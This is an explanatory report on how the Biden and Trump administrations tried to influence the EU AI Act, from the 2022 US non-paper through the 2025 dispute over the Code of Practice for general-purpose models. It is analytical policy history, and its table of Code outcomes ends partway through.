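# US government pressure on the EU AI Act under the Biden and Trump administrations

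## What the EU AI Act requires and why it matters to Washington

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and binds American companies that offer AI in Europe. Two US administrations have tried to change it. Officials under President Biden sent private comments while the EU was still drafting the law. The second Trump administration has publicly criticised EU digital rules, asked for a pause in the Act and linked tariffs to the dispute. The Act's parts bind different companies from different dates, so a European concession on one part may not resolve an American complaint about another.

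Three EU institutions shaped the text. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces some of them. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments vote, amend the proposal and must agree on a single version.

### Four levels of risk

For most AI, the duties depend on what the system is for. The European Commission's online guide, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or character and treats them worse as a result. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for an employer. A company may sell such software, but it must manage the risks, run a quality management system and put the product through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before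 the sale, and monitor it afterwards. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties. For instance, a company must tell chatbot users that they are talking to a machine. The Act imposes almost no duties on the makers of minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters.

High-risk systems fall into two groups with different timetables. Some are high-risk because of their use in areas such as hiring, exam scoring and loan decisions. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as the AI in a surgical robot.

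### The separate rules for general-purpose models

This scheme works badly for a model that has no particular purpose. The same language model can draft a birthday speech and rank job applicants, and its developer may not know about either use. The Act therefore has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build products on. The chapter's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market.

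Every GPAI provider has four main duties under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces:

- It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand it over when the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, asks.
- It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- It must have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which rights holders reserve their works from data mining.
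- It must publish a summary of the content on which it trained the model.

Developers who openly release a model and its weights (the numbers that training produces) are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there (Hogan Lovells, *The EU AI Act*, 2024).

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The legal definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks specific to "high-impact capabilities" that affect the EU market through a model's reach, or that threaten health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread through products built on the model. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. They must also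 reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A model is classed as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as the number of businesses that use it.

The Act says little about how to meet these duties. The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, for example, doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 alongside guidelines from the Commission, is meant to answer such questions. Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025) says the Code can help providers see what compliance looks like in practice. Providers that sign it may rely on it to demonstrate that they meet their duties. Providers that refuse have the same duties and must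 show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

So it is legal to refuse to sign the Code, and signatories get no immunity. When the Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026, they wrote that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies. However, the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. This semi-official status helps explain why a voluntary document drew American criticism in 2025.

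### Reach and fines

*Article 2*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the Act to any provider that places an AI system or a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A San Francisco company that sells access to its model in Berlin is covered even if it has no office in Europe. The Act also covers a foreign company that runs its AI system in its own country if someone uses the output in the EU, as when an American recruiter uses AI to rank candidates for an employer in Paris. It does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

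These rules apply regardless of a company's nationality. The recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) call for the high-risk rules to be non-discriminatory and to respect the EU's trade commitments. But a threshold based on computing power applies to the companies that train the largest models, and many of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are American. The most obvious reason for Washington's interest is that a regulator in Brussels can demand documents from leading American AI companies, test their models and fine them.

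The maximum fines are large, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* sets out the scale. For a banned practice the ceiling is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a GPAI provider that breaks its duties it is €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher. Take an imaginary company with a worldwide turnover of €200 billion:

- banned practice: 7% of €200 billion = €14 billion
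- breach of the GPAI duties: 3% of €200 billion = €6 billion

The fixed sums matter only to smaller firms. Three per cent of €500 million is €15 million, so the fixed ceiling applies to any GPAI provider with an annual turnover below €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, that ceiling would equal 15% of turnover.

The percentage applies to worldwide turnover, so sales in Ohio count as much as sales in Germany. These are maximum fines, and the usual fine may be far lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of a GPAI provider's breach and hear the company before it decides. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

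### How the text came about

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. It sorted AI by intended purpose, much as the final Act does, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. A developer would have had duties only if it offered a system for one of the regulated uses.

The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its text covered "general purpose AI systems". Requirements from the high-risk chapter would apply to any such system that customers might put to a high-risk use, but the Council left the Commission to work out later how to adapt them.

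Chatbots were in wide public use by the time the Parliament voted on 14 June 2023. Its version of the Act placed duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", who would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks and register their models in an EU database. Makers of generative AI, which produces text or images, would also have to disclose that a machine had made the content, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

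Negotiators then reconciled the versions in trilogues, closed meetings of the Parliament, Council and Commission. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note for the member states' ambassadors, describes the sequence of talks. The first trilogue took place on the day of the Parliament's vote. Four meetings up to 24 October settled the less controversial matters, including how to classify high-risk systems, but the rules for general-purpose models remained unresolved until the last round, on 6 to 8 December 2023.

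The deal created the present structure, with basic duties for all GPAI models and extra ones for those with systemic risk. The computing threshold for the stricter class, 10^25 operations, was a compromise. The Council had wanted 10^26, which would have left more models out of that class, and the Parliament had wanted a number below 10^25. Negotiators also agreed that the Commission could not fine GPAI providers in the first year of their duties. American officials commented on the drafts.

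According to europeansources.info, the Parliament formally approved the text on 13 March 2024, the Council did so on 21 May, and the Act was published on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### What applies in December 2026

The EU has changed part of the Act's original timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, and the AI part became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The table gives the current main dates.

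| Date | What starts | Effect of the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new GPAI models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as those for chatbots; the Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties | None |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | New ban |
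| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Four months' grace |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | None |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | Delayed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | Delayed from 2 August 2027 |

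The delay is thus sixteen months for a maker of CV-sorting software and a year for a maker of surgical robots. The stated reason is that standards bodies were late with the technical standards that show companies how to comply, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise those companies, so keeping the old dates would have raised costs without good cause. None of the regulation's 47 recitals mentions the United States, though legislators would be unlikely to admit to foreign pressure in a recital.

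The Omnibus also changed some of the Act's rules. It moves regulation of AI in machinery largely from the Act to the EU's machinery law. A component meant for convenience or better performance no longer counts as a safety component just because it is part of a regulated product, though it still counts if its failure would endanger people or property. Companies must help their staff understand AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

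The result is mixed for the large American developers, because the Omnibus gave companies that sell high-risk systems more time to comply but did not postpone the duties on GPAI models. It also gave the AI Office sole supervision, with some exceptions, over AI systems that a corporate group builds on its own GPAI model. A company that makes both a model and the chatbot that runs on it will therefore deal mostly with the AI Office, where it might otherwise have dealt with national authorities.

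Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from AI model providers, evaluate their models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is uncertain how much the office can do with the answers, because the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Legislators seem to have seen the problem, since the Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

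### The AI Act and the platform laws

American complaints about "EU digital rules" often lump the AI Act together with two other laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) governs competition among the largest platforms, for example whether the owner of an app store may favour its own services. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services deal with illegal content and related risks. All three apply to companies outside the EU, as Cooley's *EU AI Act* points out, but each has its own fines, and changing one law does not change the others.

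When a company builds AI into a very large platform or search engine, the Commission supervises the AI system under both the AI Act and the DSA. It starts from the risk assessment that the DSA already requires.

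## The Biden administration's objections while the law was drafted, 2021 to 2024

American officials raised most of their objections to the Act in private, while in public both sides stressed how much they agreed. Their main forum was the US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a series of ministerial meetings that began in Pittsburgh in September 2021, five months after the Commission proposed the Act. In its first joint statement, the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council (2021) opposed social scoring and called for regulation in proportion to "the risks posed by the different uses of AI". The two sides also agreed to respect each other's regulatory autonomy, so the statement did not oblige the EU to change its draft.

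The U.S. and the EU both called their approach "risk-based", but their policies were very different. The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *Joint TTC Roadmap* (2022) gave the proposed AI Act as a European example. Its American examples were the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) draft framework for managing AI risks and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Act would be binding, with large fines, whereas the American documents were voluntary. An American official could therefore support the shared approach and still object to much of the Act. The tech trade group CCIA (2024) later complained that the TTC had avoided "contentious issues", including the AI Act.

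The Biden administration's early response was mixed. National security adviser Jake Sullivan welcomed the 2021 proposal, according to Brookings' *Machines learn that Brussels writes the rules*. That November, Lynne Parker, director of the White House's AI initiative, recommended Europe's approach as a model, Reilly (2021) reported in *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe's approach to regulation*. But the US also pushed back against the proposal that year, according to Bloomberg's October 2023 report *EU's AI policy will only benefit 'Big Tech', US warns*.

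### The non-paper of October 2022

The fullest public record of what the US government wanted is a non-paper, an unofficial document that states a government's position without formally committing the government to it. The non-paper responded to a revised draft circulated in September 2022 by the Czech government, which was chairing the Council's negotiations. American officials sent it to selected officials in some EU capitals and in the Commission, according to EURACTIV's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules*. Much of the non-paper repeated comments they had sent to EU lawmakers in March.

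The U.S. government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* opens by praising the EU's "thoughtful architecture". It then makes detailed requests, including some to replace single words.

The officials wanted a narrower definition of AI. The draft still covered "hand-crafted rules-based systems", such as a program that rejects every loan application below a fixed income, and they thought such software was too simple to need a special law. They offered wording from US rules on federal agencies' use of AI, which they said captured the spirit of the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The US wording was not obviously narrow, since one of its several alternative definitions covered any system "designed to think or act like a human".

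The administration also objected that the draft identified high-risk systems mainly by a list of uses. It preferred to assess each system for its threats, its vulnerabilities, and the likelihood and size of any harm, because a system's purpose may differ from its results. For example, two hiring tools can have the same purpose even though only one affects who gets the job. The administration also wanted companies to be able to appeal if they believed they were wrongly on the list.

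The request with the most money at stake concerned general-purpose AI. The officials called the Council's plan to extend high-risk requirements to its suppliers "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because a supplier may not know who uses its system or for what. They asked the EU to separate the supplier's responsibilities from those of the companies that build on its system. They also wanted to delete provisions that might force suppliers to share trade secrets with those companies. EURACTIV noted that the leading suppliers were large American companies such as Microsoft and IBM.

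A supplier's ignorance of how its model will be used is a good reason not to make it manage every risk of every use, but a weaker reason not to make it share information. A company that builds a hiring tool knows how employers will use it but may know little about the model inside, and only the model's supplier can tell the company more.

The officials also asked for limits on access to source code. The draft let national authorities see a high-risk system's code when this was "necessary" to check that the system complied. The officials asked the EU to define "necessary", say who decides, consult the code's owner and allow an appeal, so that decisions would not be subjective or vary between countries. They also wanted authorities to return or destroy the material once they no longer needed it.

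US officials feared that the Act's technical standards would shut out foreign products, because one stated aim of the standards was to strengthen the EU's "digital sovereignty". They asked the EU to define or delete the phrase, to let non-European standards bodies contribute, and to allow references to American standards. They also wanted a way to give input to the AI Board, the body of national representatives that would advise on applying the Act.

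In their last major request, made for the US government itself, American officials sought a broader exemption for cooperation with democracies. The draft exempted foreign authorities only when they worked with European police and courts under formal international agreements. The officials replied that much police cooperation happens without such agreements, and that the exemption did not cover border control at all. They warned that many American agencies "will likely stop sharing" if the Act could force them to reveal sensitive methods to EU regulators. They also asked that police be allowed to use live facial recognition against a "credible" threat without having to show a "specific" one, and gave security at major public events as an example.

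American businesses wanted many of the same changes as the administration. In March 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote to the American and European heads of the Trade and Technology Council to oppose applying high-risk duties to all general-purpose systems. It went further than the government on source code, asking the EU to remove regulators' access to it and rely on testing what systems do.

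### A divided administration in 2023

By the spring of 2023 the Parliament was adding duties for the makers of generative AI, and the administration was divided over how to respond. Some officials in the White House and the Commerce Department supported the EU's proposed rules for products such as ChatGPT. National security officials and some people in the State Department feared that aggressive regulation would put the US at a competitive disadvantage. OODA Loop's *ChatGPT’s Riskiness Splits Biden Administration on EU’s AI Rules*, a summary of a Bloomberg story, says the dispute left the US without a coherent response when the US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC) met in Luleå, Sweden, at the end of May. The Republican senator Ted Cruz later complained that the administration worked too closely with Europe.

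At a meeting with Commission officials in Sweden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken objected to several of the Parliament's proposals on generative AI, Bloomberg reported. Bloomberg's report does not identify the proposals. In its public statement from Luleå, the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council (2023) reaffirmed the risk-based approach, added generative AI to its joint work and announced a list of 65 key AI terms. The statement does not mention the dispute, and its section on AI does not mention the AI Act.

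Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, answered the American preference for voluntary measures in an interview for Roll Call's *Europe's approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US* (2023). He said the EU had begun to consider regulation because companies' self-regulation was "no longer sufficient". He visited Washington in September 2023 and met people at the White House and the State Department, according to Axios' *An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington* (2023).

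### The State Department's analysis

At about the same time the State Department sent European officials a written analysis of the Act, with line-by-line edits to some provisions. Bloomberg obtained the documents and reported on them on 6 October 2023, while the trilogues were under way. The analysis dealt mostly with the Parliament's version, and American officials made five main criticisms:

- Some of the Parliament's rules rested on terms that were "vague or undefined".
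- The Parliament concentrated on how companies develop models. The US wanted rules to concentrate on the risks of using them.
- Compliance costs would favour large companies, which can afford them, and hurt smaller ones.
- Training large language models takes a lot of resources, so the rules would probably discourage investment in European research and products.
- The expected rise in productivity would be smaller, and jobs and investment might move elsewhere.

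One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the US had offered the comments in a spirit of cooperation. The State Department and the Commission declined to comment. The documents were still unpublished when Bloomberg described them, and its report quotes them only briefly and includes none of the edits. The report therefore does not show which provisions the State Department wanted to rewrite, or whether negotiators adopted any of its wording.

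The complaint about vague terms had some merit, since even the final Act needed a Code of Practice to spell out the GPAI duties. The warning about jobs is less convincing, because a developer that moved its laboratory from Paris to Texas would still have to comply to sell its model in France. It could avoid the Act only by staying out of the European market, which would be a loss to European customers but is a different problem from losing jobs.

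The claim about small firms needs more care. Part of the cost of compliance is fixed, because writing a copyright policy takes a small developer nearly as long as a large one. Suppose that compliance costs €2 million a year:

- developer with a turnover of €20 million: €2 million = 10% of turnover
- developer with a turnover of €200 billion: €2 million = 0.001% of turnover

The real gap would be smaller, because a company with more models has more to test and document. Bloomberg's report gives no cost estimates from the analysis, so the size of the effect is unknown, but its direction is plausible, at least for companies that train their own models.

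Most small AI companies don't train large models. They build products on a larger company's model, and the Parliament's new duties fell on the model's developer. A ten-person firm selling a hiring tool would still have had high-risk duties. To meet them, it would have needed to know how the model was trained and where it fails, and requiring the developer to provide this information could lower the small firm's costs. If the developer had no such duties, some of the work would pass to customers, who are worse placed to do it. The State Department's argument is therefore strongest for a fairly small group, the start-ups that train large models to compete with OpenAI or Google.

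This argument also fits awkwardly with the non-paper, in which American officials had argued that duties on general-purpose AI would overburden its suppliers, many of them very large. Both arguments can be true, since a rule may burden a large company but burden its smaller rival proportionally more. But large companies did not act as if they expected to gain. Roll Call reported that OpenAI and Google lobbied European governments to keep their systems out of the high-risk category. Executives from some of Europe's biggest companies wrote in June 2023 that the draft would endanger the continent's competitiveness, according to TNW's *EU’s AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns* (2023).

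Biden's own policy soon complicated the American position. After the leak, the law firm Mintz's *Foreshadowing Biden’s AI Executive Order?* predicted that the coming executive order would rely on voluntary guidelines for testing. But the order, issued on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training, security measures and safety test results. This requirement depended on how much computing power went into a model, regardless of its eventual use, so the White House was now regulating development too.

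The order was much narrower than the Parliament's text. Companies had to report to the government, but did not have to publish a summary of copyrighted training material or help the firms that built on their models. The order's general threshold was 10^26 operations, the same figure the Council favoured for the EU's stricter class of models. The Council may have taken the number from the order, or the Council and the Biden administration may both have wanted to exempt models already on sale.

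### The American requests and the final Act

The table compares the main requests with the text the EU adopted in 2024. The request to regulate uses of AI comes from the State Department's analysis, and the others come from the non-paper.

| American request | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave simple rules-based software out of the definition of AI | Uses a definition close to the OECD's; a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people | Met |
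| Assess the risk of each system | Keeps the list of uses, but lets a provider show that its system poses no significant risk | Partly met |
| Create an appeal for companies wrongly classed as high-risk | Has no special appeal process | Refused |
| Drop high-risk duties for all general-purpose AI | Drops them, but adds separate duties for GPAI models | Partly met |
| Regulate uses, not development | Regulates both | Refused |
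| Limit access to source code and protect it | Makes access a last resort and requires authorities to delete data they no longer need, but does not define "necessary" | Partly met |
| Open standards to non-Europeans | Tells standards bodies to consider international standards, but relies on European bodies to write the Act's own | Partly met |
| Give the US a voice on the AI Board | Reserves membership for EU countries | Refused |
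| Widen the exemption for cooperation between governments | Covers cooperation without a formal agreement, but only for police and courts, and requires safeguards for rights | Partly met |
| Allow live facial recognition against a "credible" threat | Keeps "specific" for most threats, with a separate test for terrorism | Mostly refused |

The officials got only part of what they wanted on high-risk systems, for example. A company whose software only puts CVs into a standard format can now argue that the software is not high-risk, although hiring is on the list of high-risk uses. Software that profiles applicants does not qualify for this exception. The officials also got what they wanted in the 2024 text on a smaller point, deepfakes in films. The maker of an evidently artistic work must disclose them, but in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

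The US probably had little to do with several of these matches. EURACTIV reported that the Czech government was already narrowing the definition of AI and the high-risk category before the non-paper arrived, and that the Americans welcomed some of its changes. The Parliament chose a definition close to the OECD's in June 2023. Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament* reported that fourteen industry groups, including Europe's carmakers, warned the Parliament against straying far from the Commission's original proposal.

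One of Bloomberg's sources said EU governments shared some of the State Department's concerns about the Parliament's text. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, but they did not get the binding duties removed. All three have large votes in the Council, and France and Germany had start-ups to protect, so they had the power and a reason to weaken the rules without American encouragement.

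American influence is easier to suspect in some small wording changes. The non-paper had objected to the phrases "digital sovereignty" and "relevant European stakeholders" in the article on standards. The final article does not mention digital sovereignty, and it refers to "all relevant stakeholders". The exemption for foreign police and courts, which had covered only "agreements", now covers "international cooperation or agreements". Few people outside government would have had much reason to care about that exemption. But another country or an EU government could have asked for the same edits, and the timing alone doesn't show who was responsible.

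The US government was dissatisfied with the result on source code. In March 2024, three months after negotiators had settled the Act, the Office of the US Trade Representative complained in its annual report on trade barriers that drafts lacked "strong, consistent, and transparent protection schemes" for proprietary information. The request for protection in the non-paper had used the same phrase.

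## Republican criticism, Vance's Paris speech and the letter against the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

Unlike the Biden administration, Republicans criticised European technology rules in public, but at first few of their complaints concerned the AI Act. Two of the leading critics in Congress were Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. Cruz mainly wanted to stop the US from copying European AI policy, and Jordan mainly attacked the DSA, the EU's law on online content. In April 2025, the Trump administration formally requested a pause of the AI Act.

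### Cruz and Jordan

In a November 2024 letter, Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on American AI policy. He suspected that some organisations had not registered with the department under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who do political work in the US for a foreign principal. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) reproduces much of the letter. Cruz's main target was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that had lobbied in Washington and commented on federal AI policy. The centre was an odd example of EU influence, because Britain had left the EU in 2020.

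Cruz's evidence about the EU itself was weaker. He mentioned its office in San Francisco, an AI treaty that the Biden administration had signed with the EU and other countries, and the EU's action against Elon Musk's platform X over alleged misinformation. He warned that anyone who imported the EU's AI policies would "carry over its censorship capabilities as well". But the EU took that action under the DSA. The AI Act's duties for GPAI models mostly concern documentation, copyright and safety, and do not list opinions a chatbot must avoid. The best argument for Cruz's view is that a duty to reduce risks to "society as a whole" is broad enough to affect what a chatbot will say.

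In 2025 Cruz used Europe as a warning to American legislators. At a Senate hearing in May he asked four witnesses about adopting an "EU-style heavy-handed" approach to AI. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reports him saying afterwards that all four thought it would be disastrous. That September he argued that Europe's "heavy-handed prior approval" approach to the internet had killed its technology industry. In remarks quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. Cruz credited the shale boom as well as technology, so even by his account regulation explains only part of the gap. The AI Act had barely begun to apply, so it explains almost none of it.

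He described his plan for AI legislation in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*. It included countering "attempts by foreign governments to censor Americans". The plan was for American law and contained no request for the EU to amend anything.

On 31 January 2025 Jordan wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, about the DSA. He claimed that the law requires platforms to have "systematic processes" for removing misleading content even when it is legal. European fact-checkers disputed this in EDMO's *US House Judiciary Chair Jim Jordan's statement about DSA*. The DSA's removal procedures deal with illegal content, but the largest platforms must also assess and reduce wider risks, such as risks to elections. Jordan feared that platforms would do so by deleting lawful posts, including posts by Americans.

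Virkkunen replied on 18 February, and the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), a staff report on the DSA, cites her reply. After visiting Brussels, London and Dublin that summer, Jordan said that European rules "create a serious chilling effect on free expression". In the committee's *Chairman Jim Jordan Leads Delegation on Free Speech in Europe* (2025), he named the DSA, the DMA and Britain's Online Safety Act, but not the AI Act. The inquiry reached an AI company in November 2025, when Jordan subpoenaed OpenAI, as the committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026) records, but the inquiry was still about foreign censorship.

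### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the new administration's best-known speech on AI regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The first summit, which Britain hosted in 2023, was devoted to safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also said he was troubled by reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that "America cannot and will not accept" this.

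Vance criticised two EU laws by name, the DSA for making companies police "so-called misinformation" and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, for the legal costs it imposes on small firms. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reported that he criticised the AI Act too, but the speech does not mention it (*Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, 2025). He probably had the Act in mind when he spoke of excessive AI regulation, since its first bans had started to apply nine days earlier. He asked for no particular change to it.

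He also argued that large companies often want safety rules because the rules protect them from competitors. The State Department had made a similar point in 2023 about the cost of compliance. His suspicion is reasonable in general, but it does not fit the dispute over the Code of Practice well, because Google and Meta were among the Code's critics.

The US then refused to sign the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed it, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment. Britain also refused, but complained that the text was unclear about global governance and avoided hard questions on national security. The declaration made few concrete commitments,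 and the US refusal had no effect on the AI Act.

Vance left before the European leaders answered. French President Emmanuel Macron said "We need these rules for AI to move forward" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). But he also favoured cutting red tape (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen likewise defended the AI Act, as a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, and promised to make compliance easier: "we have to cut red tape. And we will" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025).

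She made the promise in a prepared speech about making Europe more competitive in AI, and both she and Macron had domestic reasons to want simpler rules. It may therefore not have been a concession to Vance, who had just spoken.

### The argument over the third draft

The next dispute was about the Code of Practice for GPAI models. The Commission had appointed thirteen experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to write it. About 1,000 companies, governments, campaign groups and other participants could comment on the drafts.

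In the third draft of the Code, published in March 2025, the experts took "large-scale discrimination" off the list of risks that providers of the most capable models must manage. This angered some of the Act's negotiators, including Brando Benifei, who had led negotiations for Parliament. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they argued that the draft confused the capabilities that trigger extra duties for a model with the harms that its provider must then look for. A model may need unusual abilities to help someone build a weapon, but a widely used model can treat millions of job applicants unfairly without them. The negotiators asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not protect fundamental rights and democracy.

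Benifei suspected American influence, telling Fortune (2025) that there was pressure from the US but that it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration, because "it would never be enough". The American letter of April cannot have caused the discrimination change, which came before it. The new administration's general hostility might have contributed, but Benifei offered no direct evidence of this in the interview.

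### The démarche of April 2025

In April the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission and several European governments a letter opposing the third draft of the Code. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported the letter on 25 April. Four days later, *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described a detailed commentary and called the American move a démarche, a formal diplomatic request. That made it more official than the Biden administration's non-paper. It also asked for more, since the US wanted the Commission to pause implementation of the whole AI Act, or at least fix the Code.

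Other accounts of this request vary. According to an anonymous source in The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, the Americans wanted the Act on hold unless the EU dealt with their complaints. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* has them insisting that the Commission withdraw the Code. Bertuzzi had seen the commentary, and the five changes it sought make sense only if the US was willing to accept a revised Code:

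- more flexibility for companies
- less prescriptive detail
- a closer fit with the AI Act
- stronger protection of trade secrets
- a clearer explanation of how the Code relates to EU copyright law

The first two overlap, since a less detailed Code leaves companies more choice. The request about trade secrets continued a Biden-era complaint.

The letter's main legal argument was that "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" (quoted in Haeck, 2025, *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*). In one sense this is true of any useful code, since the Act leaves the details open. The complaint is stronger where the Code asks for a step that the Act leaves optional. For example, the Act requires adversarial testing but does not require companies to hire outsiders to do it, while the Code's third draft asked for independent outside assessors, with exceptions.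 But the Code was voluntary, so it could not legally require this step of every company.

European officials did not publicly answer the argument in detail. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed receipt of the letter and said that companies signing the Code would benefit from "increased trust" and less administrative work. Benifei told Haeck that the Code should not be "designed primarily to make AI model providers happy", but he was replying to criticism from industry. The warmest response, reported in MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*, came from a leading AI scientist, who said the drafters should treat the American comments as helpful suggestions. That is compatible with Benifei's view, because drafters can use a good technical suggestion without accepting a pause in the law.

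### The missed deadline

The Commission missed the legal deadline of 2 May for finishing the Code, a week after the American letter became public. The letter may have added to the delay, but it was probably not the main cause. In Kroet's *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, an official in the Commission's AI Office attributed the delay to participants' requests for more time to comment. CCIA, the trade group, blamed months of debate over proposals that went beyond the Act. The timetable was already slipping by the end of April, when a Commission consultation gave May or June as the expected date.

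Companies had been pressing for changes for much longer than the US government had. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, called the Code "overly prescriptive" when the second draft was still current. Haeck found that the US letter echoed complaints that technology companies and their lobbyists had already made.

Companies also had better access to the drafters. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that model providers attended special workshops with them, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Fifteen US companies took part, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Charities, publishers and small firms mostly had to vote for questions online with emojis. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) also complained in June that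 the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting ended.

The Commission denied favouring anyone. CCIA added that model providers made up only 5% of the participants, or about 50 of 1,000. But a headcount is a poor measure of influence when only a few participants get meetings and the rest are polled. Consulting the companies closely made sense because they would have to follow the Code and knew most about their models, but it would also have given them many chances to weaken the Code.

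### The final Code

The Commission received the final Code on 10 July 2025 and refused to pause the Act. According to King & Spalding's *No Stop the Clock for the EU AI Act* (2025), the GPAI duties would start on 2 August with no grace period, although the fine-free first year agreed in 2023 still applied. Dawn reported that some European technology firms had also wanted a delay. The Commission was therefore resisting pressure from European companies as well as Washington.

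The US got more of what it wanted in the text of the Code. The table compares how the third draft and the final version handle the five American demands.

| American demand | Final Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More flexibility | Recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, though the third draft also left companies some choice | Partly met |
| Less prescriptive detail | Cuts the safety and security commitments from sixteen to ten, partly by merging them | Partly met |
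| Closer fit with the Act | Keeps independent outside evaluation, with exceptions | Mostly refused |
| Stronger protection of trade secrets | Still relies mainly on the Act's own confidentiality rules; lets companies remove sensitive commercial information from published safety summaries | Little clear change |
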